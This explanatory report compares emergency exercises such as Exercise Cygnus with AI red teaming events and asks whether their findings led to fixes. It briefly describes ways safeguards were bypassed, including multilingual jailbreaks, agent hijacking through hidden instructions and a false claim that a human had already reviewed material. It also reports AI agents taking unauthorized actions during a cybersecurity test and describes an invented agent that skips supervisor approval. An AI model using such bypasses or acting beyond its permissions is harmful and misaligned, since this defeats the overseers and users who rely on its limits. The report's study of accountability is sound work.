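The managers also described a lesson that police forces did learn. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, every SWAT team in the country changed its tactics for active shooters within 18 months. Parents everywhere were frightened, the police involved admitted they had handled it wrong, and the new procedure went to every department through an existing law enforcement network. By contrast, fire departments took five years and lost many firefighters before they set up teams to rescue their own crews, although many in the service already knew such teams were needed.

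### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004, FEMA and the state of Louisiana brought officials from about 50 organizations to Baton Rouge for five days to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. It had winds of 120 miles per hour, pushed water over the levees around New Orleans and forced more than a million people to leave. The participants drafted rescue, shelter and medical care plans, which federal, state and local officials were then supposed to finish together.

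They had a draft by early 2005, but a funding shortage at FEMA delayed the follow-up workshops, and some took place only weeks before Katrina struck on August 29. The House committee that investigated the response concluded in 2006 that officials had not finished acting on Pam's lessons.

Thousands of people in New Orleans had no way to evacuate on their own. Donahue and Tuohy point out that officials had anticipated this, yet the city's unfinished plan didn't specify how the evacuation would work or who was responsible for it. Some people with a role in the plan didn't know they had one.

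Other preparations did help. Louisiana had improved its plan for reversing inbound highway lanes after traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, and about a million people got out before Katrina. State health officials also set up medical staging areas like those they had planned during Pam. But the highway plan helped people with cars, and the harder problem of moving everyone else was still unsolved.

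### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

Britain's Exercise Cygnus is much better documented, because a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence traced what happened to the exercise's findings. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined how well the country had prepared. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, chairs the Inquiry.

Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the health service, local agencies and prisons took part in Cygnus. The scenario put them in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the general conclusion that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social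 care, which couldn't expand to take them.

Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. Prime Minister Theresa May called it the greatest risk the country faced, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the general conclusion of Cygnus. The ministers asked for a program of work, and in March the Cabinet Office and the health department set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to run it. The table shows how far some of the main tasks had progressed by January 2020.

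| Task | Position in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Draft an emergency bill | Done |
| Plan for a large number of deaths | Partly done |
| Plan how health and social care would expand | Unfinished |
| Update the 2011 pandemic strategy | Unfinished |
| Consider asking non-essential workers to stay home | Left out of the board's work plan |
| Plan for pandemics with different characteristics | Left out of the board's work plan |

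The board was supposed to finish all its work by early 2018. In August 2017, a senior official warned that the health department still hadn't committed enough resources. In April 2018, two ministers reported progress and promised another update in early 2019. The board didn't meet from November 2018 to November 2019, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. It next met on January 23, 2020, about a week before Britain confirmed its first COVID-19 cases.

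By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Scotland had done better, with eight incomplete when the pandemic began.

Preparing for a no-deal exit took staff away from pandemic planning in all four nations of the UK, but Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. The exit work also had some benefits, since the government increased its stocks of critical medicines and, according to one minister, recruited about 15,000 people whom it could later move to the pandemic response.

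In February 2016, a smaller exercise, Exercise Alice, came closer to the real threat by simulating an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people.

Exercise Alice ended with 12 actions. One was to write a briefing paper on South Korea, and another was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was supposed to assign the actions but never did. Some were partly carried out, but these two were not. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood more fully how Asian countries responded.

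British officials did act on some lessons. After a 2015 exercise showed that hospitals would struggle with several Ebola patients at once, the health service created a program for dangerous infections and commissioned four new treatment centers for airborne diseases. Hallett considers this a notable success for small outbreaks, but the centers had eight beds in total, too few for a pandemic.

South Korea made much larger changes after its MERS outbreak. It added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it rapidly found and isolated people with COVID-19. Like the police after Columbine, South Korean officials were responding to something that had already happened to their own public, whereas British officials had only read about the MERS outbreak and rehearsed for one in a day-long exercise.

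### Crimson Contagion

The US health department ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019 and ended it with a four-day exercise involving federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and it killed 586,000 Americans.

A draft after-action report from October 2019 described officials who were unsure which agency was in charge and where the money would come from. States didn't know how to request supplies, and the country couldn't make enough protective equipment. The health department, FEMA and the White House would have had to settle these questions together. The draft became public only in March 2020, when *The New York Times* published it.

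By then the same problems had appeared in the real response. The health department led it until mid-March, when the White House gave FEMA the lead, and states competed with one another for masks and ventilators.

The final exercise took place only about five months before the first confirmed American case. No government could have built a domestic mask industry in that time, so the shortage is weak evidence that officials ignored the exercise. Their failure to decide which agency would lead is harder to excuse, because that decision did not require building factories.

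### How findings get lost

These cases suggest several reasons why organizations don't act on the findings they record, but the evidence doesn't show which matter most. It comes largely from officials explaining their own failures, and a lack of staff is more comfortable to admit than a lack of interest. Neither Hallett nor Donahue and Tuohy systematically compared findings that organizations acted on with those they neglected.

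**Some actions have no owner, or an owner without resources.** Nobody was given a deadline for Alice's actions. Cygnus had a board, a work plan and a due date, but still stalled. The ministers' subcommittee that set up the board, and was supposed to ask about its progress, never met after February 2017. An improvement plan needs a senior person who will notice if the owner stops working on it and who can find more staff.

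English and Welsh councils couldn't act on some exercise findings because the findings were kept secret from them. The association that represents the councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, through a legal case another organization had brought. It learned in 2022, from the Inquiry, that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive testified that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning, though this was easy to say after the pandemic.

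Publishing every detail could make people less candid, so the approach suggested earlier for AI developers, a detailed internal report and a shorter public one, would suit governments too. Donahue and Tuohy also propose legal protection for people who report problems.

Lessons can be lost when leaders change. Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, almost two years after Cygnus. He told the Inquiry that hearing about the exercise and the board had reassured him, because there was a structure to deal with the problem. Within months the board had stopped meeting. New leaders are often told what arrangements exist and have to ask separately whether they are producing anything. Hallett recommends an archive of past exercises, which would help successors who want to consult it but wouldn't make anyone do so.

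Some actions are worded so that nobody can check whether they were carried out. At their meeting in February 2017, ministers agreed that the program should include "consideration of more radical measures" to control transmission. Officials could have satisfied this with a single discussion, and the board's work plan left it out. If ministers had asked officials to produce, by December, a costed plan for quarantining 10,000 people, its absence would have been obvious. An AI developer has the same problem with an action such as "consider stronger monitoring".

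According to Hallett, British governments had become so focused on holding exercises and writing reports that the reports were "an end in themselves". One of the American managers said that writing an after-action report takes so much work that people feel they have learned the lesson, even though nobody has put it into training. When a grant or regulation requires only a report, an agency can also meet its obligation just by filing one.

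Britain planned for the wrong threat, influenza. No British exercise before 2020 practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Cygnus began in week seven, so nobody had to try to stop the virus early on. If the board had completed all 22 lessons, Britain would have had better plans for hospitals and social care but still no system for mass testing. That would have been single-loop learning, because Britain would have improved its influenza plan without asking whether influenza was the right threat to plan for.

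Choosing a better scenario isn't enough, however. Alice featured a coronavirus, and its findings were still not acted on. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or the public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how the country might stop a disease as unfamiliar as the one in Alice if it spread as widely as the one in Cygnus. An AI developer that rehearses a jailbreak in one exercise and a stolen model in another should likewise ask what would happen if thieves removed a stolen model's safeguards.

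### The charge of hindsight

Officials who neglected a finding can fairly reply that it looks decisive only after the disaster. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Inquiries are especially prone to this bias because they start from the disaster and search backward for warnings.

Agencies also have far more findings than they can act on at once. Five US departments received 281 corrective actions from three events between 2010 and 2012. Suppose an agency has 300 findings and fixes 240 of them, which is an excellent record. If a disaster then tests 30 of the 300 at random, about six will be ones the agency had not fixed (30 × 0.2). An inquiry could harshly criticize the agency for those six without mentioning the 24 it had fixed.

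Britain's government also had other emergencies to handle. The Cabinet Office had moved staff to more urgent work during at least 32 events since 2009. If Britain had left the European Union without a deal in 2019 and run short of medicines, an inquiry might have asked why officials had been working on a hypothetical influenza pandemic.

One way to test the objection about hindsight is to judge officials by what they had decided before the disaster. Britain's ministers had called pandemic influenza the country's greatest risk, and their officials had accepted the work and set a deadline two years before COVID-19 arrived. The officials missed that deadline and had completed only eight of 22 lessons (36%) after more than three and a half years. The US departments, by contrast, reported closing over 90% of the actions from their 2010 and 2011 exercises.

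When a finding recurs across exercises, that is further evidence of its importance. In June 2003, after the SARS outbreak, a British exercise called Shipshape raised contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the need for a strategy for care homes. Later exercises raised many of the same subjects. A single finding among hundreds is easy to overlook, but one that several exercises produce over 13 years deserves higher priority, whatever happens next.

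The objection is stronger against claims about what the repairs would have achieved. Hallett writes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its past exercises. That is plausible for care homes and quarantine planning, but nobody can measure it. The comparison with South Korea and Taiwan is also selective, because witnesses pointed to countries that did well. The objection also largely holds for the equipment shortages in Crimson Contagion, because there was so little time to act.

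Organizations can protect themselves from being judged unfairly in hindsight by recording what they decide not to do. The Inquiry recommends that governments report to their legislatures at least every three years on which recommendations they have accepted or rejected, and on the costs of tolerating a risk compared with those of reducing it. Such a record helps reviewers distinguish a reasonable decision that turned out badly from a finding that everyone forgot. For an AI developer, it could be one line in the improvement plan stating who decided to postpone a repair, why, and when they will reconsider it.

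### The Inquiry's remedies and Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak through several waves. She says governments should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will take each step. Both would go into a single online archive. She also wants outside experts to act as a red team and challenge the planning of exercises, because planners who share an assumption are unlikely to write a scenario that exposes it.

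These remedies address secrecy and missing owners directly. They do less about funding, because a government can publish an action plan and then not pay for it. The deadlines should still make neglect easier to see, since anyone who knows the due date can tell when a report is missing. By contrast, few people outside the government could have known that the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had stopped meeting.

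In its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government agreed to hold regular pandemic exercises but said it had to balance them against exercises for other risks. It also agreed to publish the findings of its largest national exercises unless there was a good reason not to, such as national security. Its guidance adopts the three-month and six-month periods as best practice, but the Government warned that a public report on the largest exercises might take up to 12 months.

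Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first major test of these promises and involved thousands of people from all four nations. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three main exercise days, in September and October, covered in turn how the disease emerged, how to contain it and how to reduce its effects.

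Pegasus corrected two faults of Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and by starting the players at the beginning of the outbreak, when they still had a chance to contain it. The table compares Pegasus with the Inquiry's recommendations.

| Recommendation | Pegasus |
|---|---|
| An exercise at least every three years | Held in 2025, nine years after Cygnus, with no firm commitment to a three-year interval |
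| Every stage of a pandemic | Three stages in 2025, with recovery planned for summer 2026 |
| A report within three months | Promised for winter 2026 |
| An action plan within six months | A general pandemic strategy in March 2026 that used early findings |

Whether the report is late depends on when the exercise ended. In *Disease Control*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Ashley Dalton (2025) gave November 5, 2025, as the end of live participation. Counting from that date, the Inquiry's deadline was February 5, 2026, and even the government's 12-month deadline passed on November 5, 2026. The government could instead count from the recovery phase, which a minister said in January would take place that summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A winter report would then be slightly late or close to on time. But any organization could postpone its report indefinitely by adding another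 phase, so planners should set the date from which the deadline is counted before the exercise begins.

The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early findings from Pegasus and came out before the full report on the exercise. The health department published the strategy, which replaced the influenza strategy of 2011, on March 25, 2026, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), a notice from Britain's association of public health directors. That was less than five months after live play ended, whereas the update to the 2011 strategy that officials planned after Cygnus was still unfinished more than three years later. But readers in March couldn't tell which early findings the new strategy had left out, because the report that would list them was still months away.

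## Whether AI red teaming events have changed the organizations involved

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could trace what happened to the 22 lessons of Exercise Cygnus because it had the power to demand evidence. Nobody has investigated an AI red teaming event in this way. The evidence on these events comes from organizers' reports, companies' blog posts, news stories and interviews with red teamers, and most of it covers the testing much better than what happened afterwards.

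### Five checks for an event

A finding changes an organization only if several people each do their part. Five questions follow it from the tester's screen to the organization's habits:

1. Did someone record the finding?
2. Did it reach a person who could act on it?
3. Did anyone change something as a result?
4. Did anyone retest the change?
5. Did a plan or working practice change, beyond the single flaw?

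Suppose a tester gets past a filter by writing in Gujarati, logs the prompt and the answer, and sends them to the engineers who build the filter. The engineers retrain it, and a second tester tries new prompts in the same language. So far, the company has repaired one flaw. It meets the last check only if it also takes a step such as adding Gujarati to the tests every later filter must pass.

Organizers can also learn from an event and, for example, change how they score the next one. Below, "yes" requires a public statement from someone in a position to know, and "unknown" means that no such statement settles the question. Developers often don't announce repairs, so "unknown" does not mean that nothing changed.

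### DEF CON, 2023

In August 2023, AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran what they called the first public red teaming event for generative AI. It took place at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. By the organizers' count, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with language models.

The format resembled a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers score points by solving security puzzles. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reports that participants looked for 21 kinds of failure, such as false statements and bias, in models from eight developers.

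The organizers recorded the findings well, publishing a report and an open dataset of conversations in which models had produced harmful content. But the report came out about eight months after the event. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) points out that the event covered only text models.

The dataset was public, so the developers could read it, but it is unknown whether any of them fixed a model because of it. If a newer model refuses a prompt from 2023, that doesn't show the dataset led to the change, because developers were also running their own tests. The clearest follow-up came from one of the organizers, Humane Intelligence, which used the dataset in 2024 to create a bug bounty program that rewards people for finding flaws.

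### NIST's ARIA pilot, 2024

In the fall of 2024, the US standards agency NIST ran a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Humane Intelligence organized the public red teaming, which was open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports 457 participants. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel guide state false information, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

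NIST chose these harmless tasks as stand-ins for serious ones. A plot twist, for example, stood for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. This let the public take part safely, but few developers would urgently fix a system because it revealed a plot twist.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications. Annotators then judged 508 dialogues from red teaming, ordinary use and a fixed set of prompts. The full report (NIST, 2025) lists their uncalibrated answers on whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. The 111 times (15%) they couldn't tell matter because a developer can't repair a violation until someone decides that one occurred.

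The pilot's main product was a method for combining these judgments into a risk score, and NIST plans to improve the method. In the pilot, staff worked out which questions measured which qualities only after the testing. They now intend to do this while writing the questions, much as emergency planners write the evaluation guide before an exercise. It is unknown whether the five organizations changed their applications.

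### CAMLIS, 2024

The 30 highest scorers in the ARIA contest won places at a second event in October 2024. It took place in Arlington, Virginia, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security.

Companies had applied to have their systems attacked. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the targets were Meta's language model Llama, a platform for building AI models, a generator of video avatars and an AI security product. In two days, the red teamers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For instance, Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

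The event also tested whether red teamers could use NIST's own list of generative AI risks. They found some of its categories too vague.

The red teamers wrote a report, but the government never officially published it. One of them confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), after *WIRED* wrote about the report in August 2025. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the magazine that officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent department declined to comment.

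Some findings probably reached the companies anyway. In an earlier post, *Red Teaming 2*, the same participant describes talking at the conference with engineers from Microsoft, Meta and other developers. Those engineers may have seen a few attacks, but that would have told them less than a list of all 139. It is not known whether any company fixed anything.

The missing report mattered most for Llama. Anyone can download the model and build products on it, so organizations other than Meta could have acted. A company running a Llama chatbot for customers in India could have added a filter for Gujarati if someone had told it about the problem. Sharing findings privately with the developer can't reach all of these companies.

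In July 2025, the administration's AI plan called for similar testing and ordered changes to NIST's risk framework, including removing the word "misinformation". That change was political and doesn't make a vague category clearer, so it doesn't count as a lesson from CAMLIS.

### Singapore's nine-country challenge, 2024

In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on bias that covered nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Participants attended in person or online. A model can avoid a stereotype in English but repeat it in Thai, which a tester who speaks only English would not notice.

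*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that the challenge provided data for new tools, such as benchmarks, and identified areas for further work that Singapore's government is pursuing. A benchmark would be a lasting change in practice, because testers could run it on every later model. However, staff from both organizations that ran the event helped write the paper, and it describes the follow-up in a single sentence. It is unknown whether any developer repaired a model.

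### CISA's exercises and playbook

CISA used its June 2024 tabletop exercise to help write a shared plan for AI security incidents. In September 2024, it held a second exercise at the San Francisco offices of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. This one simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector.

CISA published the plan, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, in January 2025 and credited both exercises with shaping it. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and flaws, what to include, and what CISA will do with the information.

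No other event covered here led so directly to a new plan. The second exercise, in September, also let a group try out the ideas from the first on a different industry, but it wasn't quite a retest because participants were still helping to write the playbook. A proper retest would involve giving the finished playbook to people who had no part in writing it and measuring how long a report takes to reach the right person. It is unknown whether CISA has done this or whether the companies that took part changed their own plans.

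### Government testing of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025

The best evidence of fixes comes from private testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies described the results on September 12, 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. At first, the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user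 on other websites.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, but it doesn't say whether CAISI tried the attack again. Five failures in a row would have been good evidence that the fix worked against the original attack, because an attack that succeeds half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

The sources disagree about who first thought the flaws were unexploitable. OpenAI says it was CAISI, while CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* says it was OpenAI's engineers. If CyberScoop is right, the company might have set aside a serious report had the testers not persisted. OpenAI is probably the more reliable source because it took part in the work, but it also has more reason to prefer its own version.

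The second project covered the full cycle from finding weaknesses to retesting the fixes. From May 2025, AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

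AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to train its filters further. AISI also tested the product from end to end and found settings that let harmful material in or out without moderation, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. A universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it, so an ordinary user would probably have been banned before completing one. OpenAI gives no figures for this improvement. The number of hours or warnings per successful attack, before and after the repairs, would have let outsiders judge it.

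Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses in the filters that protect its Claude models. Testers could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic says it patched. They also found a jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges well enough to evade the usual detection methods. Anthropic says it responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

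The redesign resembles double-loop learning, because engineers questioned an assumption behind the safeguards instead of blocking one more prompt, but it was still a technical change. The institutes also commented on Anthropic's standards of evidence, its monitoring and its plans for responding quickly. Anthropic calls these comments invaluable but doesn't name any plan it changed because of them.

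Anthropic gave the testers access to new versions as it improved its safeguards, which allowed them to retest the repairs. Anthropic doesn't report the result of retesting any particular flaw. One repair was unfinished at the time, because Anthropic was still using a jailbreak from the testers' automated attack system to improve its filters.

Both governments supported these accounts. NIST credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at the two companies, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes the work as finding and fixing flaws. But both refer readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. The testers know what they found, so their support is some evidence, but it is weaker than an independent report because the companies chose which findings to describe.

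### More recent cases

Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security contests, hosted the 13-model competition mentioned at the start of this reference. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents and succeeded at least once against every target model.

Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. Developers therefore have a reason to share findings, since a flaw in one company's model may also exist in others. Several leading developers helped CAISI, AISI and Gray Swan publish the analysis, so the findings reached people who could act on them. CAISI will use the data to improve its tests and to advise on future competitions. It is unknown whether the developers repaired their models.

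In 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions while AISI was testing them on a cybersecurity challenge. Seventeen of these involved Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). In August, Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behavior had contributed. It paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its containment and monitoring.

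In the simulation described earlier, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. This is a kind of retest, though not under real conditions.

Anthropic then declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The *Financial Times* reported that the decision caused concern inside the British government, which says the collaboration continues. Neither side has publicly explained the decision, so it may be unrelated to the incident.

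A temporary pause would fit HSEEP's advice to fix a known problem before exercising the same capability again. Leaving out an experienced outside tester is harder to defend, because AISI can then no longer find flaws in time for them to be fixed before launch. An organization can therefore pass the check on changed practices and still be worse prepared, so it also matters whether the change was an improvement.

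### What red teamers say about follow-up

Two interview studies help explain why so little is known about repairs. Both rely on red teamers' accounts of what usually happens to findings, rather than tracking findings through a company's records.

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and event participants and observed three public events. They found that organizations rarely told outside red teamers what they had done about a problem. One tester heard that the developer might use the team's prompts to update its safety filters, and thought the content policy might change too, but never learned whether either happened. A cybersecurity practitioner thought the work could be a waste of time because developers hadn't built a process for feeding the results back.

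Interviewees also explained why a finding may not lead to a simple repair. One strange output isn't enough to justify a new policy, so staff look for similar cases and try to measure how common the problem is. Problems that they don't measure early have to wait. Even when staff take up a problem, they may not be able to correct the model itself, because retraining a large model costs millions of dollars, so they often change the filters or the software around it instead.

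Responsibility for reducing a harm can also be split between companies. An engineer who trains models told the researchers that people like her know how to reduce a harm but can't control how customers use the model. Customers control that use but may not know how to reduce the harm, so a finding that reaches only one of the companies may not lead to any change.

The interviews that Singh and colleagues quote date from the second half of 2023, before the government institutes began the testing described above. Practice at the largest developers may have improved since then. Companies may also have fixed problems without telling the testers.

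*Organization Matters* looks at pressures inside organizations. Its 17 participants worked on red teaming in China as employees, contractors, managers or university researchers. They were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year of experience in the field.

The study groups these pressures as resistance, mediocrity and inertia. Resistance often arose because testing started late. Eleven participants described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. At that point, a serious finding can delay the launch. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win, because this would avoid trouble later. In the weather project mentioned earlier, the testers broke into systems that the defenders could not secure because the weakness was in the basic design.

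Mediocrity meant doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One expert checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand banned terms, which leaves little room for discovering a new kind of harm. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant one.

Testers who knew the system too well fell into routine. Some looked for flaws where they knew the developers had been working, and so missed flaws elsewhere. In one case, a manager told testers to skip attacks already published online, assuming engineers would have fixed them. Without retesting, the team would not have known if the engineers had fixed only some of them.

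Red teamers' low status made these problems worse. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in such positions can record a flaw but have little power to make anyone fix it. When an intern leaves, the organization may also lose what they know about unfixed flaws.

In one positive account, staff at a company testing an AI therapy system arranged for a counselor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress. The study can't show how common good or bad practice is, because the researchers found participants through social media and personal referrals and spoke to too few people to calculate meaningful percentages. They also didn't check the accounts against company records.

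### Private learning and other aims

Developers may be learning far more than is publicly known. During the 2025 testing, AISI and OpenAI spent months finding and repairing flaws, but most of the details became public only when the companies chose to publish them. Companies have good reasons to withhold details. Attackers could use a published description of an unrepaired flaw, and Singh and colleagues warn that mandatory disclosure might lead companies to run easier tests or fewer of them.

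The public record would look the same whether developers were learning a lot or very little from red teaming events. Suppose two companies each receive 100 findings, and one repairs 80 while the other repairs ten. If each publicly describes five repairs, an outsider can't tell which company repaired more. Companies also tend to publish their successes, so the accounts from 2025 can show that repairs happen but not how often.

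A company could settle this without revealing any prompts by publishing how many serious findings it received in a year, how many it repaired, how many of the repairs passed a retest, and how long the work took. Counts can obscure differences in severity, but they would still distinguish the first company from the second.

Another defense of public events is that many of them were never meant to get systems fixed. ARIA aimed to develop a method of measurement, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not leading to fixes in an application such as a meal planner. Some events are mainly educational. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, SeedAI and a local group, Black Tech Street, ran an event that combined testing with practical uses of AI, such as planning the launch of a business.

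Participants in such events describe benefits. One student at DEF CON said that many of her peers planned to work on generative AI when they returned to college. A cybersecurity practitioner valued the event because people who have made a chatbot say anything they like may trust it less afterwards. These benefits resemble the first two levels of the Kirkpatrick model, reactions and learning. As in emergency exercises, the evidence does not show whether participants later behave differently. Organizers would need to ask them again months later whether they had changed how they use AI.

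An event meant to educate can also fall short. One participant in Tulsa thought beginners had been given too much too soon, and compared it to feeding caviar to a baby. Another student at DEF CON liked the idea of giving communities more power over AI but worried that companies were really there to harvest data. Her worry is more credible when developers don't report what they did with the results. People who give up their time to find flaws can reasonably expect to hear whether anyone fixed them.

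Organizers should therefore say in advance which aim an event has. DEF CON's organizers wanted both to educate the public and to find flaws, so it is fair to check whether the flaws were repaired. For an event that aims only at measurement, it is better to look for changes in the organizers' own methods.

### The checks case by case

The table applies the five checks to each event. Developers or testers reported repairs to AI systems only where the two had worked together in private. Close contact probably helped, since engineers could ask questions and testers could try again the following week. But in these cases, companies also wrote the public account themselves. Organizers wrote most of the reports on the public events, and they may not know what developers did later. They could fill in much of this missing information by asking each developer the five questions six months after the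 event and publishing the answers, including any refusals.

| Event | Recorded | Reached someone able to act | Something changed | Change retested | Wider plan or practice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Yes, in a report and open dataset | Available to developers, but their use of it is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for developers; an organizer started a bug bounty program |
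| ARIA pilot, 2024 | Yes, in a public report | Yes for NIST, unknown for developers | Unknown | Unknown | NIST plans to improve its scoring method |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Yes, in a report never officially published | Probably in part, since company engineers attended | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore challenge, 2024 | Yes | Yes for Singapore's government, unknown for developers | Data for new benchmarks; repairs to models unknown | Unknown | Under way, according to the organizers |
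| CISA's two exercises, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, a new playbook | In part, while participants were still developing it | Yes for CISA, unknown for the companies |
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one business day | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in several parts of the system | Yes, in repeated rounds | In part, through changes to policy enforcement |
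| CAISI and AISI's tests of Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Testers saw later versions; results for each flaw unknown | Yes, a redesign of the safeguards |
| Gray Swan's agent competition | Yes | Yes, several developers helped publish the analysis | Unknown | Unknown | CAISI plans to improve its tests; unknown for developers |
| AISI's cybersecurity test, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, tighter containment and monitoring | In part, in a simulation with a newer model | Yes, Anthropic paused some outside tests |

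## A red teaming exercise for an AI developer, designed step by step

A company can run an exercise to find out what happens internally after someone reports a flaw in its AI, which outsiders can rarely see. The exercise below is invented, including the company, its staff, the dates and the results, but the laws and published guidance are real.

Larkfield, a large AI developer, sells an agent that schedules work in warehouses and can start and stop machines. The agent must get a supervisor's approval before it restarts a conveyor belt. In March 2027, an outside researcher reports that the agent sometimes skips this step when people give it instructions in Swahili.

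Nobody in the scenario attacks the agent. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That analysis predates today's agents, so the share may have changed. More recent evidence supports choosing a failure in one language, since Llama's safeguards failed in several languages at CAMLIS in 2024.

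### The legal deadlines

The planners start with the law because it sets the only time limits that Larkfield can't choose. The table compares the reporting rules in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of California's law, with those in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
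| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The same |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the legal notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced the enforcement unit in November 2026. Illinois also has a frontier AI law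 that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a real company would need a third column for Illinois.

California and New York define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers bodily injury or death caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

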